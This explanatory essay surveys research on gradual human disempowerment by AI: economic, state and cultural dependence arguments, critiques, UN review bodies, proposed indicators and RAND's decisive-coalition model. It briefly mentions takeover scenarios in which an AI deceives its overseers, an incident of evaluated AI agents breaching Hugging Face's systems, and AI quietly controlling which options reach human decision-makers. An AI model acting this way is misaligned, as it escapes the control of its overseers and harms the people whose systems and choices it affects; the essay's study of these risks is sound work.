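# Indicators of gradual AI disempowerment and criteria for an international declaration

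## Gradual disempowerment and the bodies that could review it

Gradual disempowerment is the incremental loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation in them. A group of AI researchers described this process under that name in January 2025. It has no single moment of crisis. For example, a company lets software choose its suppliers, a ministry lets it screen benefit claims, and readers let it select their news and later write it. Each handover can be sensible on its own, but the concern is their combined effect and whether people could still take the decisions back if they regretted handing them over.

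When a disease spreads or a harvest fails, an international body can examine the evidence and formally find that an emergency exists. No body does this for a loss of human influence to AI, which would be harder to treat as an emergency because it is slow. Researchers have proposed signals to watch, including the shares of economic and government decisions that AI makes, the loss of human expertise, and dependence on a few AI suppliers. Whether any of these could support an international declaration depends largely on how well they can be measured, but the first step is the argument that there is a loss of human influence to measure.

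### Why institutions might stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that large institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The larger reason, in its account, is that economies, states and cultures depend on human labour and thought, and so need people who are fed, educated and reasonably willing. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. The paper does not claim that present institutions are just, only that they produce roughly what people want.

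The simplest version of the argument is economic. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and payments for labour have stayed near 60% of it for over a century. Farmers, hauliers and baristas earn a living by supplying coffee, and the buyer pays for it with money earned from other work. If AI does the work more cheaply, then by default most of the money no longer goes to workers. Households then lose income, and with it their say over what the economy produces.

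States depend on people too, for taxes, for soldiers and officials, and for compliance with the law. Governments that needed skilled workers and motivated armies had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on revenue from sources such as oil, as an existing example of what happens when that dependence is weak: citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can buy the loyalty of the elites it needs. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would be in a similar position. It might also have automated police and soldiers, which would not refuse orders as humans sometimes do.

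*Gradual Disempowerment* acknowledges that culture is the most awkward case, because culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. The paper's argument is evolutionary. Ideas and customs have so far needed human hosts, and a belief that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. Culture that AI systems produce, pass on and consume would lack this limit.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the economy, the state or culture to correct one another moves the problem instead of solving it. If wages collapse, for example, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens who live on state payments no longer fund the state, so it gains economic leverage over them just as its own reasons to listen to them are weakening. Companies that profit from automation can meanwhile spend some of the profit on lobbying and on influencing public opinion, which makes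 further automation easier. All three systems influence one another, and nothing in those links favours human interests in particular.

The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous, perhaps more so than now, but make a shrinking share of the decisions. Growth could be rapid, crime low and public services efficient. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-driven industries outbid them for land and energy. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. The usual measures of prosperity may therefore be poor warning signs, since they could look good through much of the process.

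Gradual disempowerment differs from the better-known AI takeover scenario, in which a very capable system with its own aims seizes control in a recognisable event, perhaps after deceiving its overseers for a time. Gradual disempowerment requires no leap in capability. It could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked, because firms and governments hand over more to AI to keep up with rivals that already have. Switching off a misbehaving system would not help, and an investigator would have no specific incident to put a date on. Kulveit and colleagues nonetheless think the outcome could be as bad and as permanent as that of a takeover.

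### Would people let it happen?

The main sceptical reply is *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), published in August by a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences. Jedlička welcomes the attention to society in gradual scenarios but finds the society in them oddly passive, with the public looking on as technology advances and institutions drift. Jedlička argues that the feedback loops in these scenarios all make matters worse, and that there are none in which a harm provokes a reaction that limits it.

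On this view, such reactions are common in history. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička also cites hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage training data, and the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which demanded rules on AI use. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may organise better than weavers could. Jedlička doubts that AI would spread uniformly enough to produce a "global and permanent" loss, because the institutions of the United States, the European Union and China differ so much, and considers a future with diverging paths, reversals and possibly violence more likely.

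The complaint that Kulveit and colleagues say little about organised conflict is fair. They do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer "not necessarily", because those who resist the pressure to automate lose out to those who do not. The main disagreement is about leverage. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and AI would remove that need. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, that suppressed revolts can entrench the existing order, and that some paths may still end in the disempowerment the scenarios describe. Resistance therefore looks most promising early, while people's labour and consent are still needed, which makes early evidence of disempowerment more valuable.

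Jedlička also stresses that descriptions of society can change it. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, and a widely believed forecast of machine dominance may provoke the opposition that prevents it. A published indicator of human influence could have a similar effect, because a warning that influence was declining might prompt people to protect it. If the indicator then improved, that would not show that the warning had been false.

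Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for each domain, such as AI's share of GDP, but acknowledge that many of the systems in question have no outside reference point for judging how well they serve people. They say it is still an unsolved problem how to tell AI that helps people do more from AI that displaces their influence, and where the tipping points lie beyond which human influence is critically compromised. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, though they believe it is still possible to intervene.

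In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual analysis of how AI risks might unfold, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) partly fill the first gap by distinguishing delegation from disempowerment. They argue that people who hand a task to a machine may keep the right to overrule it, a workable replacement, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent when people have no realistic way to regain control, and this could happen even if they are materially comfortable. Observers can therefore look for the remaining ways to regain control, although these are much harder to count than delegated tasks.

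### Indicator, threshold, declaration

This section uses three terms, illustrated here by a town that monitors its river for floods. An indicator is a quantity measured repeatedly in the same way to show whether a condition is changing, such as the water level read each morning from a scale on the town's bridge. A threshold is a value of an indicator, or a rate of change, at which a stated action is due. For example, the council might decide to close the riverside road if the water reaches three metres or rises by half a metre in a day. A declaration is a formal finding by an authorised body that stated criteria are met, as when the official authorised by law certifies that the conditions for a flood emergency exist.

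The three do not always occur together. For example, water can pass the three-metre mark in a town where nobody has the authority to make a declaration. The best-known international declaration is the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The World Health Organization (WHO) formally declares one under the International Health Regulations when a health event in one country threatens others and may call for a coordinated response.

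Most of the scale needed to measure human influence over AI-run systems is missing. In its *Preliminary Report* of July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that nobody has yet turned human oversight of AI into a measurable requirement. The panel is also the most obvious candidate to do the measuring.

### Who could carry out a review

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, by resolution 79/325. The Assembly appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and its first co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel is mandated to produce an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, along with thematic briefs on urgent matters. The UN neither reviews nor approves its findings.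 According to a web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*, the coming annual report is to inform an intergovernmental meeting in May 2027.

The July report from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI discusses autonomy and dependence in scattered places. A chapter on flourishing, autonomy and child safety covers people who come to rely on AI companions. Elsewhere, the panel warns that most countries depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt, and that concentrated AI capabilities could undermine democratic accountability. In its list of evidence gaps, the panel writes that existing evidence on how AI affects autonomy captures snapshots "but not the cumulative trajectory". Gradual disempowerment is almost entirely a claim about a cumulative trajectory, so the panel has in effect reported that it cannot yet assess the claim.

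The panel's mandate would limit a review in two ways. The resolution confines the panel to the non-military domain, but armies are one of the places where Kulveit and colleagues expect the state's need for people to weaken. The panel also has no power to declare anything. It can publish an alarming finding, as it did in September, but such a finding does not oblige any government to act. However, the panel has said it is ready to take on new tasks from member states, and a regular review of human influence could be one.

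The September finding appeared in the panel's first thematic brief, which covers an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), the brief defines loss of control as people no longer being able to dependably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Gradual disempowerment is different, because people could have little remaining influence over how their country is run even if every AI system in it stopped on command. The brief does show that the panel can work quickly between annual reports when an incident prompts it to.

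On 21 September, the day the brief was released, several panel members spoke about the tone of the debate at an event in New York. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* reports that the news agency AFP had asked them about recent public statements on AI's dangers, particularly one by Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic. Coxon had said that the people building AI think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, answered that scientists should invest in working out what they know and do not know, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa objected to a debate in which AI risk is "either existential", with killer robots on the way, or hardly matters, and said the truth was more nuanced. Bengio asked for a distinction between what scientists know and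 what they can only plausibly extrapolate, where experts still disagree.

The UN's experts were not playing down the danger in these remarks. They spoke as individual members, and the word "apocalyptic" appears in the headline but in none of the quotations. Bengio also called for a global discussion that included "the severity of the risks", and the panel's press release that day said that the traditional model of safeguarding was "unravelling". None of the reported remarks concerned gradual disempowerment, though it fits Ressa's complaint rather well because it is a serious risk that doesn't involve killer robots. The remarks also suggest that, to satisfy this group, a declaration would have to put measured facts first and label extrapolation as such.

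Resolution 79/325 also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the panel's reports are meant to inform. According to Fudan University, the panel provides scientific evidence for the policy discussions at the Dialogue, whose sessions alternate between Geneva and New York. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and a United Nations notice (2026) schedules the next for New York in May 2027. The July agenda included human oversight of AI systems, AI divides and international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

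The panel's report was the Dialogue's scientific input this year. According to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), the session produced a general call for inclusive and collaborative governance. Making formal findings would be a new function for a forum of this kind, and its participants are far from ready to agree on one. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that governments and companies do not agree on the risks, the safeguards required or who should set them. However, the Dialogue includes governments, which the panel does not, and some of the language for a finding already exists. When the panel's report came out, Secretary-General António Guterres warned that governments and the public would have "less say" in how things turn out the further AI develops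 without common rules (United Nations, 2026).

The International AI Safety Report is older than both. It grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Bengio chairs it. It synthesises research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI for governments. An interim edition, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came first, and a full report followed in January 2025, ahead of a summit in France. The latest edition dates from February 2026. Editions have appeared roughly once a year, but their timing has followed the summits, and no UN resolution mandates them.

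This report comes closer to the subject because its 2026 edition treats human autonomy as a risk area. It includes early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and lead people to accept its output unchecked. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) summarises a session on that edition, where Bengio singled out AI agents that work for long periods with access to credentials and the internet, which reduces human oversight. But the report provides evidence and leaves policy to governments, and it cannot make a declaration either. A periodic review could start within any of these arrangements next year. A declaration would need a new mandate, which governments would be unlikely to grant without knowing the criteria.

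### Four questions for every indicator

Any proposed criterion has to get past the difficulties that have come up so far. Four questions cover most of them.

1. Can statisticians measure it regularly, and comparably across countries? A single survey gives another snapshot, and a series that exists only for the United States cannot support an international finding. If Jedlička is right that AI will spread at different speeds under different governments, the comparison between countries may be the most informative part of the data.

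2. Does it track loss of influence, and not mere use of AI? A tax office that runs every return through AI may have given up very little, if its staff can spot a bad result and reverse it. Another office might use AI less and be unable to work without it. A count of AI use would rank the two the wrong way round.

3. Is there a defensible threshold? The town can explain its three metres by pointing to the height of the road. Someone who proposes to raise an alarm when AI makes 40% of some class of decisions has to say why the figure is not 30% or 60%, and say it to governments and companies with a strong interest in disputing the answer.

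4. Would the indicator cross that threshold while reversal is still possible? The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes an evidence dilemma, citing the International AI Safety Report: policymakers can act now on thin evidence, or wait for better evidence and perhaps find it too late to intervene. A flood at least goes down by itself. Lost influence may not, and the governments that would have to act on a late warning are among the institutions that would by then have less need to listen.

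## The first list of proposed indicators and the objection to it

Kulveit and colleagues followed their argument with a list of things to measure in the economy, culture and politics. They gave no formulas or thresholds, so anyone using the list has to decide exactly what to count and then find out whether someone already counts it.

### Money and company decisions

One proposed indicator is AI's share of GDP, which the paper proposes to treat as a category separate from labour and capital. National accounts divide the income from production mainly between workers' pay and the profits of those who own the equipment. Income from AI systems now counts as profit for their owners, as income from a warehouse does. To measure AI's share separately, statisticians would need to know how much of each firm's profit comes from work that AI did.

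The US national accounts have no line for AI, according to Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. Both work at the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the accounts. AI is counted within broader categories such as semiconductors, software and IT services, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) adds that it is often impossible to identify which services incorporate AI.

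One remedy is a satellite account, a set of supplementary statistics that regroups the national accounts around a theme such as tourism. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) describe what an AI version would involve. BEA's tables track three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking but have only one general category for engineering services, so compilers would need outside data to identify the AI-related part of chip manufacturing, software publishing, data services and research. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, which oversees the international accounting standard, has endorsed the guidance note *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, so an internationally comparable series is at least conceivable.

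In May, PIIE (2026), an economics institute in Washington, published a first estimate, which put US "AI GDP" at about $250 billion for 2025, less than 1% of the economy. This covers only the output of the AI industry, and Kulveit and colleagues want a wider measure. If a law firm replaces ten junior lawyers with a cheap subscription, AI GDP rises by the price of the subscription, while the saved salaries become profit for the firm or lower fees for its clients. Falling AI prices widen the gap between AI GDP and the amount of work AI does. PIIE estimates that, after adjusting for quality, AI GDP was growing by roughly 2,600% a year, but the dollar total grew far more slowly. AI could therefore do a large part of the economy's work while AI GDP remained a small share of GDP.

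The fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes would be closer to the concern, but much harder to measure. Someone would have to define a major decision (a factory closure, say, and perhaps a change to the pricing formula in every shop), collect a sample from many firms, and settle when AI has "mainly" made one. Board minutes record who voted for a closure, but probably not that a model drafted and ranked the three options the directors saw. Regular surveys cover easier questions. The Adoption Monitor, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched in June, uses surveys and international data to track how far workers and firms have taken up AI.

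Unsupervised AI spending is money that software commits without a person approving the purchase. Payment companies could count it if every transaction showed whether a person or software had authorised it. But when an AI agent uses its owner's card, the purchase looks like the owner's. It is also unclear which automated purchases should count, because automated systems were buying shares and advertising space in milliseconds long before anyone wrote about gradual disempowerment. Anyone compiling a useful data series would have to separate new delegation from old and decide whether a monthly budget that a person sets once counts as supervision.

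### Songs, companions and laws

For culture, the paper proposes measuring the share of widely consumed content that AI produces. Charts and viewing figures already show what is widely consumed, but there are no reliable labels for who or what made each item. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup #2*, a newsletter by one of the paper's co-authors, reported in late 2025 that at least six AI or AI-assisted artists had entered the Billboard music charts within two months. People had written the lyrics for all the biggest successes. A count needs a rule for classifying songs with human-written lyrics and a synthetic voice, and the total could depend heavily on that rule.

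The depth of people's relationships with AI is harder to measure. Hours of use are easy to log, but someone may use a chatbot all day for work and feel no attachment to it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closer to measuring depth by examining the content of many real conversations with AI assistants. It found users treating the AI as an authority figure, and assistants writing complete scripts for value-laden personal decisions, which users then seemed to follow word for word. The potential for disempowerment also rose over time in user feedback data, for uncertain reasons. People who send feedback may differ from those who don't, so this is only weak evidence of a rise among users in general. Still, researchers could repeat this measurement, and it captures something other than the amount of use. The main drawback for an international review is that AI companies control the conversation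 data.

The political indicators include the complexity of legislation, a proxy for whether people can still understand their laws. Software can count the words, cross-references and nested exceptions in a statute book. For many countries it could also do this for past decades, giving the measure a pre-AI baseline that most of the others lack. But laws were already growing more complex for reasons unrelated to AI, such as lobbying for tax exemptions. A citizen with a good AI assistant may also understand a long statute better than people used to understand short ones.

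To measure AI's role in courts, police forces and armies, an inspector would have to list the decisions each body takes and record whether AI informs, recommends or makes them. Armies, unlike courts, do not publish much of what they do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military systems could shrink in steps too subtle to detect until people have already ceded their authority. It says that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework to define it, even for the military alone. It suggests that forecasting methods or long-running studies might then detect the decline early, though defence ministries would have to release the data.

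The last political indicator is whether democratic mechanisms still change outcomes. Political scientists have long compared what voters say they want in polls with what legislatures then enact, and an indicator could build on that work. A weak link between the two is not always a fault, however, because constitutions deliberately stop majorities from doing certain things, such as seizing a particular company's property. Showing that AI had caused a decline would also be hard. In an earlier edition of the newsletter, *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, the author used to give AI lobbyists as the standard example of economic power turning into political power, but now observes that people with an economic interest in AI are already turning one into the other themselves. Voters could therefore lose influence because of AI even if no AI system had any role in politics.

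### From the list to a dashboard

Kulveit and colleagues present the list as unfinished. They say that researchers do not know where the tipping points are, cannot easily tell helpful augmentation from displacement, and still need a way to measure whether any intervention works. The tipping points may also differ between countries, since an AI share of GDP that is harmless under one country's institutions could be dangerous under another's.

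Raymond Douglas, one of the co-authors, raised more questions in a 2025 post, *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*. Researchers would need a representative set of indicators and some way to account for important things that are hard to measure. They would also have to make the results useful to governments, which may have their own reasons to want less human influence, and deal with Goodhart's law, under which a measure tends to stop being informative once people have a reason to hit a target for it. For example, if a law capped the share of decisions that AI could make, agencies could comply by having an official click "approve" on each one. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for the research organisation RAND, still found no widely accepted metrics for the erosion of human decision-making.

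A public dashboard called *Tracking AI Influence* has started publishing figures anyway, citing gradual disempowerment as its reason. It aims to collect metrics of AI's influence over important functions of society, and pairs a panel of key indicators with a news feed on government, business and society. It was set up out of concern that AI is taking over human roles in labour, creativity, governance, companionship and decision-making, which is close to the original list. But the dashboard aims to show how much influence AI has, so readers have to infer how much people have lost. That inference is safe when the total is fixed, as with seats on a committee. It is less safe when a doctor makes better diagnoses with an AI system's help, because the system has gained influence and the doctor may have lost none.

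Two similar projects give more detail on where such numbers can come from. ThinkWright's *AI Delegation Curve* combines nine domains, including hiring, credit decisions and medical diagnostics, into a single score from 0 to 100. Each domain uses three or four indicators, drawn from transparency reports, regulatory filings, surveys and public benchmarks. ThinkWright describes the score as the percentage of consequential decisions that AI makes, but an index built from rescaled indicators is not a percentage of decisions. Benchmarks are a further problem because they measure what AI can do, which may differ greatly from what people let it decide. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues against combining such data into one series, because investment, adoption by firms, robot installations and electricity demand come from different statistics and describe different things.

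The *AI Dominance Monitor* publishes daily scores for AI's penetration of labour, the military, government and the media. It draws on three public data feeds and five web searches by Claude Sonnet, an AI model. Only results that count as confirmed events or data points can change a score, which excludes predictions and commentary. However, the scores are not strictly comparable from day to day because they depend on what the searches find.

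### Using AI without losing influence

A short forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, argues that many proposed metrics do not distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone used AI to write all of their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered in any important sense, and many people would be pleased that AI was doing so much valuable work. This objection applies to all three dashboards and to much of the original list.

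AI's share of GDP or of popular music could rise just as fast whether people tell AI what they want and get it or no longer have a say. The objection mostly doesn't apply to the complexity of legislation and the effectiveness of democratic mechanisms, because these indicators concern what people can understand or change, not how much AI is used. For the same reason, changes in them provide little evidence about whether AI is responsible.

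Adoption figures are still useful for deciding where to look, since AI is unlikely to have displaced many people from decisions in a sector that barely uses it. The post suggests combining them with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a given sector. It then proposes several more direct signs of disempowerment.

A survey is the cheapest indicator and the easiest to repeat in every country each year. But people can be wrong about their own position. One commenter on the post asked about the humans in the film *The Matrix*, who think they are living in the late 1990s and would presumably report nothing wrong. *Who's in Charge?* counts inaccurate beliefs about reality as part of what makes a person disempowered, and someone with such beliefs is badly placed to report their own disempowerment.

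A second sign is that people become less able to predict important features of a system's behaviour. The post's example is an artist, who is empowered if they can realise a particular vision, whereas prompting current AI to make art is more like curating its output. An inspector could test this in an office by asking caseworkers to predict what their software will decide on 20 new files. This seems practical, and it would distinguish between two offices with identical software. However, people can predict a system without controlling it, as a prisoner may know exactly when the doors will lock.

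The post also proposes looking for rubber-stamping, where a person formally approves AI decisions without really checking them. Testers would send the human overseer examples that ought to be flagged and count how many get through. Airport security services similarly project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. A commenter who liked the idea pointed out that such tests tend to cover errors that are expected and easy to stage. They also don't measure how the institution around the overseer responds. An official may spot a bad decision and say nothing for fear of liability, or report it correctly to a department that takes months to respond. A good score would therefore show that the official is paying attention, but not whether the official can change anything. The test is still clearly better than adoption figures, because a bad score is direct evidence that the human check has failed.

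### Formal measures of individual power

All of these tests depend on some idea of what it means to be empowered, which the comments show is unsettled. One commenter asks whether the people in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, who have no power over the machine Minds, are empowered or are pets, and then whether society empowers a typical person today. Sienicki and Sienicki use a scale from 0, for no meaningful agency, to 1, for strong human influence, but they call it shorthand. The scale depends on judgements about which forms of influence matter, and it does not specify how people share that influence.

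Mathematical definitions are meant to be more exact. One, also called empowerment, is the largest amount of information that a person's choice of action can transmit to the resulting state of the world. Someone with eight buttons that reliably produce eight different outcomes has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, while someone whose buttons all do the same thing has none. A related quantity, POWER, measures how well an ideal decision-maker could do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. The forum post mentions both kinds of measure and warns against relying on them too literally. In its example, an AI gives a person a remote control for the whole universe without explaining the buttons, and the person gains little real power.

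Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, offer a measure that deals with the remote control rather well. They start from a person's chance of attaining each of many possible goals, with a discount for goals that take longer. The person's power, in bits, is then

I = log₂ (C₁² + C₂² + … + Cₙ²)

where C₁ to Cₙ are those discounted chances. The square is their suggested setting for a parameter that can take any value above 1, and it rewards reliability. Leaving the discount aside, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different results between them, has a 50% chance of any one result and scores log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits. The chances come from a model of how people actually behave, including what they don't know, so unlabelled buttons count for little.

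Heitzig and Potham combine individuals' power into one score, using a formula that gives the most weight to the people with the least power. With the formula's inequality parameter set to 1, two people with 3 bits each have a combined score of 2. If one of them has all 6 bits and the other has none, the score is about 0. The average would be 3 bits in both cases, so it would not show a shift of power from the public to a few owners of AI.

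*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) addresses the problem of augmentation and displacement more directly. Its index is what a person could have attained alone minus what they can expect to attain with an AI adviser, both judged by the goals they had at the start. A positive value means the adviser has left them worse off. The baseline is clear, but the index includes a credit for a benevolent adviser, so a person could score well while becoming less able to secure anything by their own choices. The paper also leaves for later work the case where advice changes the goals themselves, which is a large part of the worry about culture.

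These measures are far from usable as official statistics. Calculating them requires a model of the world, a set of possible goals and a model of how people pursue those goals, and nobody has these for a country. Heitzig and Potham designed theirs as an objective for AI systems to pursue, and leave large-scale estimation to a companion paper. A commenter on the forum post also suggests that counting attainable outcomes may miss how well a tool suits its user. Programming sound waves directly can in principle produce any sound, but the commenter finds a piano empowering in a way that programming is not, because its interface suits human hands and ears.

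Individual power also fits the original concern poorly. Heitzig and Potham calculate one person's chances by averaging over everything that other people might want. A single voter almost never decides a national election, so abolishing elections would barely lower that person's score. People mostly steer economies and states collectively, so a measure of that influence has to count groups, as Moon and Boudreaux's coalition metrics do.

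## RAND's model: counting the groups that can decide

Moon, a mathematician, and Boudreaux, a policy researcher, published their model of collective agency in April 2026. *When the Machine Decides* (2026), a Washington Stand opinion column about the RAND report, describes collective agency as humanity's capacity to make consequential choices about shared resources, institutions and the social environment. Moon and Boudreaux therefore look at which groups could settle a matter if their members agreed, and how many people those groups contain.

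### Decisive coalitions on a five-seat board

A decisive coalition is a group whose members, if they agree, settle the outcome whatever everyone else wants. On a five-seat board that decides by majority, any group of three or more members is decisive, which makes 16 decisive coalitions. A minimal decisive coalition is one that could no longer decide if any member left. The board has ten of these, one for each way of choosing three members from five.

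Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics. The distribution of decisive coalitions describes where the power to decide lies, and on this board it is even because each person belongs to six of the ten minimal coalitions. The size of minimal coalitions is the number of members who must agree, here three. Their composition is who those members are, in particular how many are human and how many are AI.

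Suppose the company gives two of the seats to copies of one AI model that always vote together. The copies then count as one member with two votes. Four minimal coalitions remain: the AI with any one of the three humans, or the three humans together. Each includes a human, so the AI cannot carry a vote alone. If the company gives the AI a third seat, the AI has a majority and is the only minimal coalition. The two remaining humans can still attend, argue and vote, but their votes cannot change the outcome.

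| AI seats | AI share of seats | Minimal coalitions | Humans only | Humans and AI | AI only | Chance that one human's vote decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 37.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 40% | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 25% |
| 3 | 60% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The last column treats every combination of the other members' votes as equally likely and the AI copies as one member. With two AI seats, for example, the AI and two of the three humans can vote in eight ways. The third human's vote decides the outcome in two of them, when only the AI is in favour and when only the other two humans are.

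The AI's share of seats rises by 20 percentage points at each step, while a human's chance of casting the deciding vote stays the same at first, then falls by a third, then drops to zero. At 40%, the AI already settles every question on which the three humans disagree, but it still needs at least one of them to win a vote. At 60%, it can win without any of them. Someone who tracked only the share of seats would see no difference between this last step and the earlier ones.

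This result depends heavily on the copies voting together. If three unrelated AI systems held the three seats and voted independently, the board would still have ten minimal coalitions, and nine of them would include at least one human. So anyone who uses the metrics must decide which AI systems to count as a single member.

AI systems may form large blocs. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through programming interfaces, so one failure could affect many companies at once. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that a few models may in effect make decisions that millions of different people used to make. But copies of one model may disagree if their users give them different instructions, and models from rival companies may agree because they learned from much the same text.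 An analyst could test this by giving these systems the same past board papers and counting how often they reach the same answer. Humans form blocs too, for instance when one shareholder appoints three directors, so a fair comparison has to treat human blocs the same way.

### The social choice theory behind the model

The idea of a decisive coalition comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision. The field's best-known result is the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) introduces it with an older puzzle, in which three people rank three options, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each person's are consistent.

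Arrow asked whether any procedure could turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking without circles. He also required that the group prefer A to B whenever everyone in it did, and that its ranking of A and B depend only on how people ranked those two. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, the only procedures that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, in which the group always follows the preferences of one particular person.

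One proof works by shrinking a decisive coalition. It starts with the whole group, which is decisive because the procedure respects unanimity. Suppose any decisive coalition of at least two people is split into Reds and Blues. The Reds rank the options A, B, C, the Blues rank them C, A, B, and everyone else ranks them B, C, A. The Reds and Blues all prefer A to B, so the group must rank A above B. If the group also ranks A above C, the Reds have prevailed over everyone else, because only they prefer A to C. Otherwise, C is at least level with A and therefore above B, so the Blues have prevailed, because only they prefer C to B. A further step shows that a coalition able to win one such contest alone can win all of them, so either the Reds or the Blues are decisive by themselves. Repeating the argument leaves one decisive person.

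Real institutions escape Arrow's conclusion by giving up one of the conditions, as majority voting does when it allows circles, so the theorem does not predict that power in them will drift towards one member. Moon and Boudreaux instead use coalitions to follow how the power to decide shifts as AI enters an institution. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes adding AI to deciding groups, making small changes and observing the effect on the coalitions.

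*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) also uses social choice theory, with the aim of giving people more control over AI. It treats the development of an AI system as a series of collective decisions and judges the procedures for making them. Such decisions complicate the count on the board, because if the shareholders had jointly decided how the AI should vote, its seats would to some extent be theirs.

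### Three pathways to lost influence

In the pathway that Moon and Boudreaux call human disenfranchisement, the number of people in decision-making roles falls. For example, a department might have a panel of five officials who approve large grants by majority vote. It introduces software to check applications, decides that the panel now has less to do, and cuts it to three. The number of minimal coalitions falls from ten, each with three people, to three, each with two. The size metric would change, but the composition metric would not, because every member is still human. If the department later let the software approve grants by itself, it would have removed people from the decision altogether.

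AI enfranchisement means that AI systems gain decision-making power and become part of the deciding groups, as on the board. An organisation is unlikely to give software a formal vote, and people may dispute whether the change has happened. *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (Robles, 2026) reports on a lawsuit in which a contractor alleges that the US Army inappropriately used AI to make a $450 million award. The Defense Department increasingly uses AI to evaluate bids. An official signs the contract whether or not the AI system is part of the deciding coalition, so a list of who signed would not show the difference. The system is part of the coalition if its scores in effect pick the winner, but not if officials use the scores as one input and regularly depart from them.

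In the remaining pathway, AI agenda control, AI has no vote but shapes which options reach the people who vote. Boudreaux told RAND that this mechanism is the most subtle because people would not know about the options AI had excluded.

Suppose the three people with circular preferences are officials who vote on two options and then put the winner against the third. If they start with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If they start with B against C, the final winner is A, and if they start with A against C, it is B. Software that only sets the order of votes could therefore choose the result, provided the officials always vote for what they prefer. Political scientists have found such circles to be fairly rare, though. Leaving options off the agenda is probably the greater danger, because it works whatever people's preferences are.

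US rule-making may be an example. Agencies invite the public to comment on proposed rules, and AI tools now sort the comments, according to the campaign group Revolving Door Project. If the software files an unusual objection among thousands of form letters, officials may never consider it. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports a related concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. Sorting comments still falls short of controlling the agenda, particularly if officials also read a sample of the originals.

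An AI's control of the agenda can leave the metrics unchanged or even make them appear to improve. If five officials decide by majority but can adopt only what the AI has put on their list, every minimal coalition contains three officials and the AI. Minimal coalitions have grown from three members to four, which would look like an improvement to an analyst who treats shrinking coalitions as the warning sign. One who counted only the votes on listed options would see no change.

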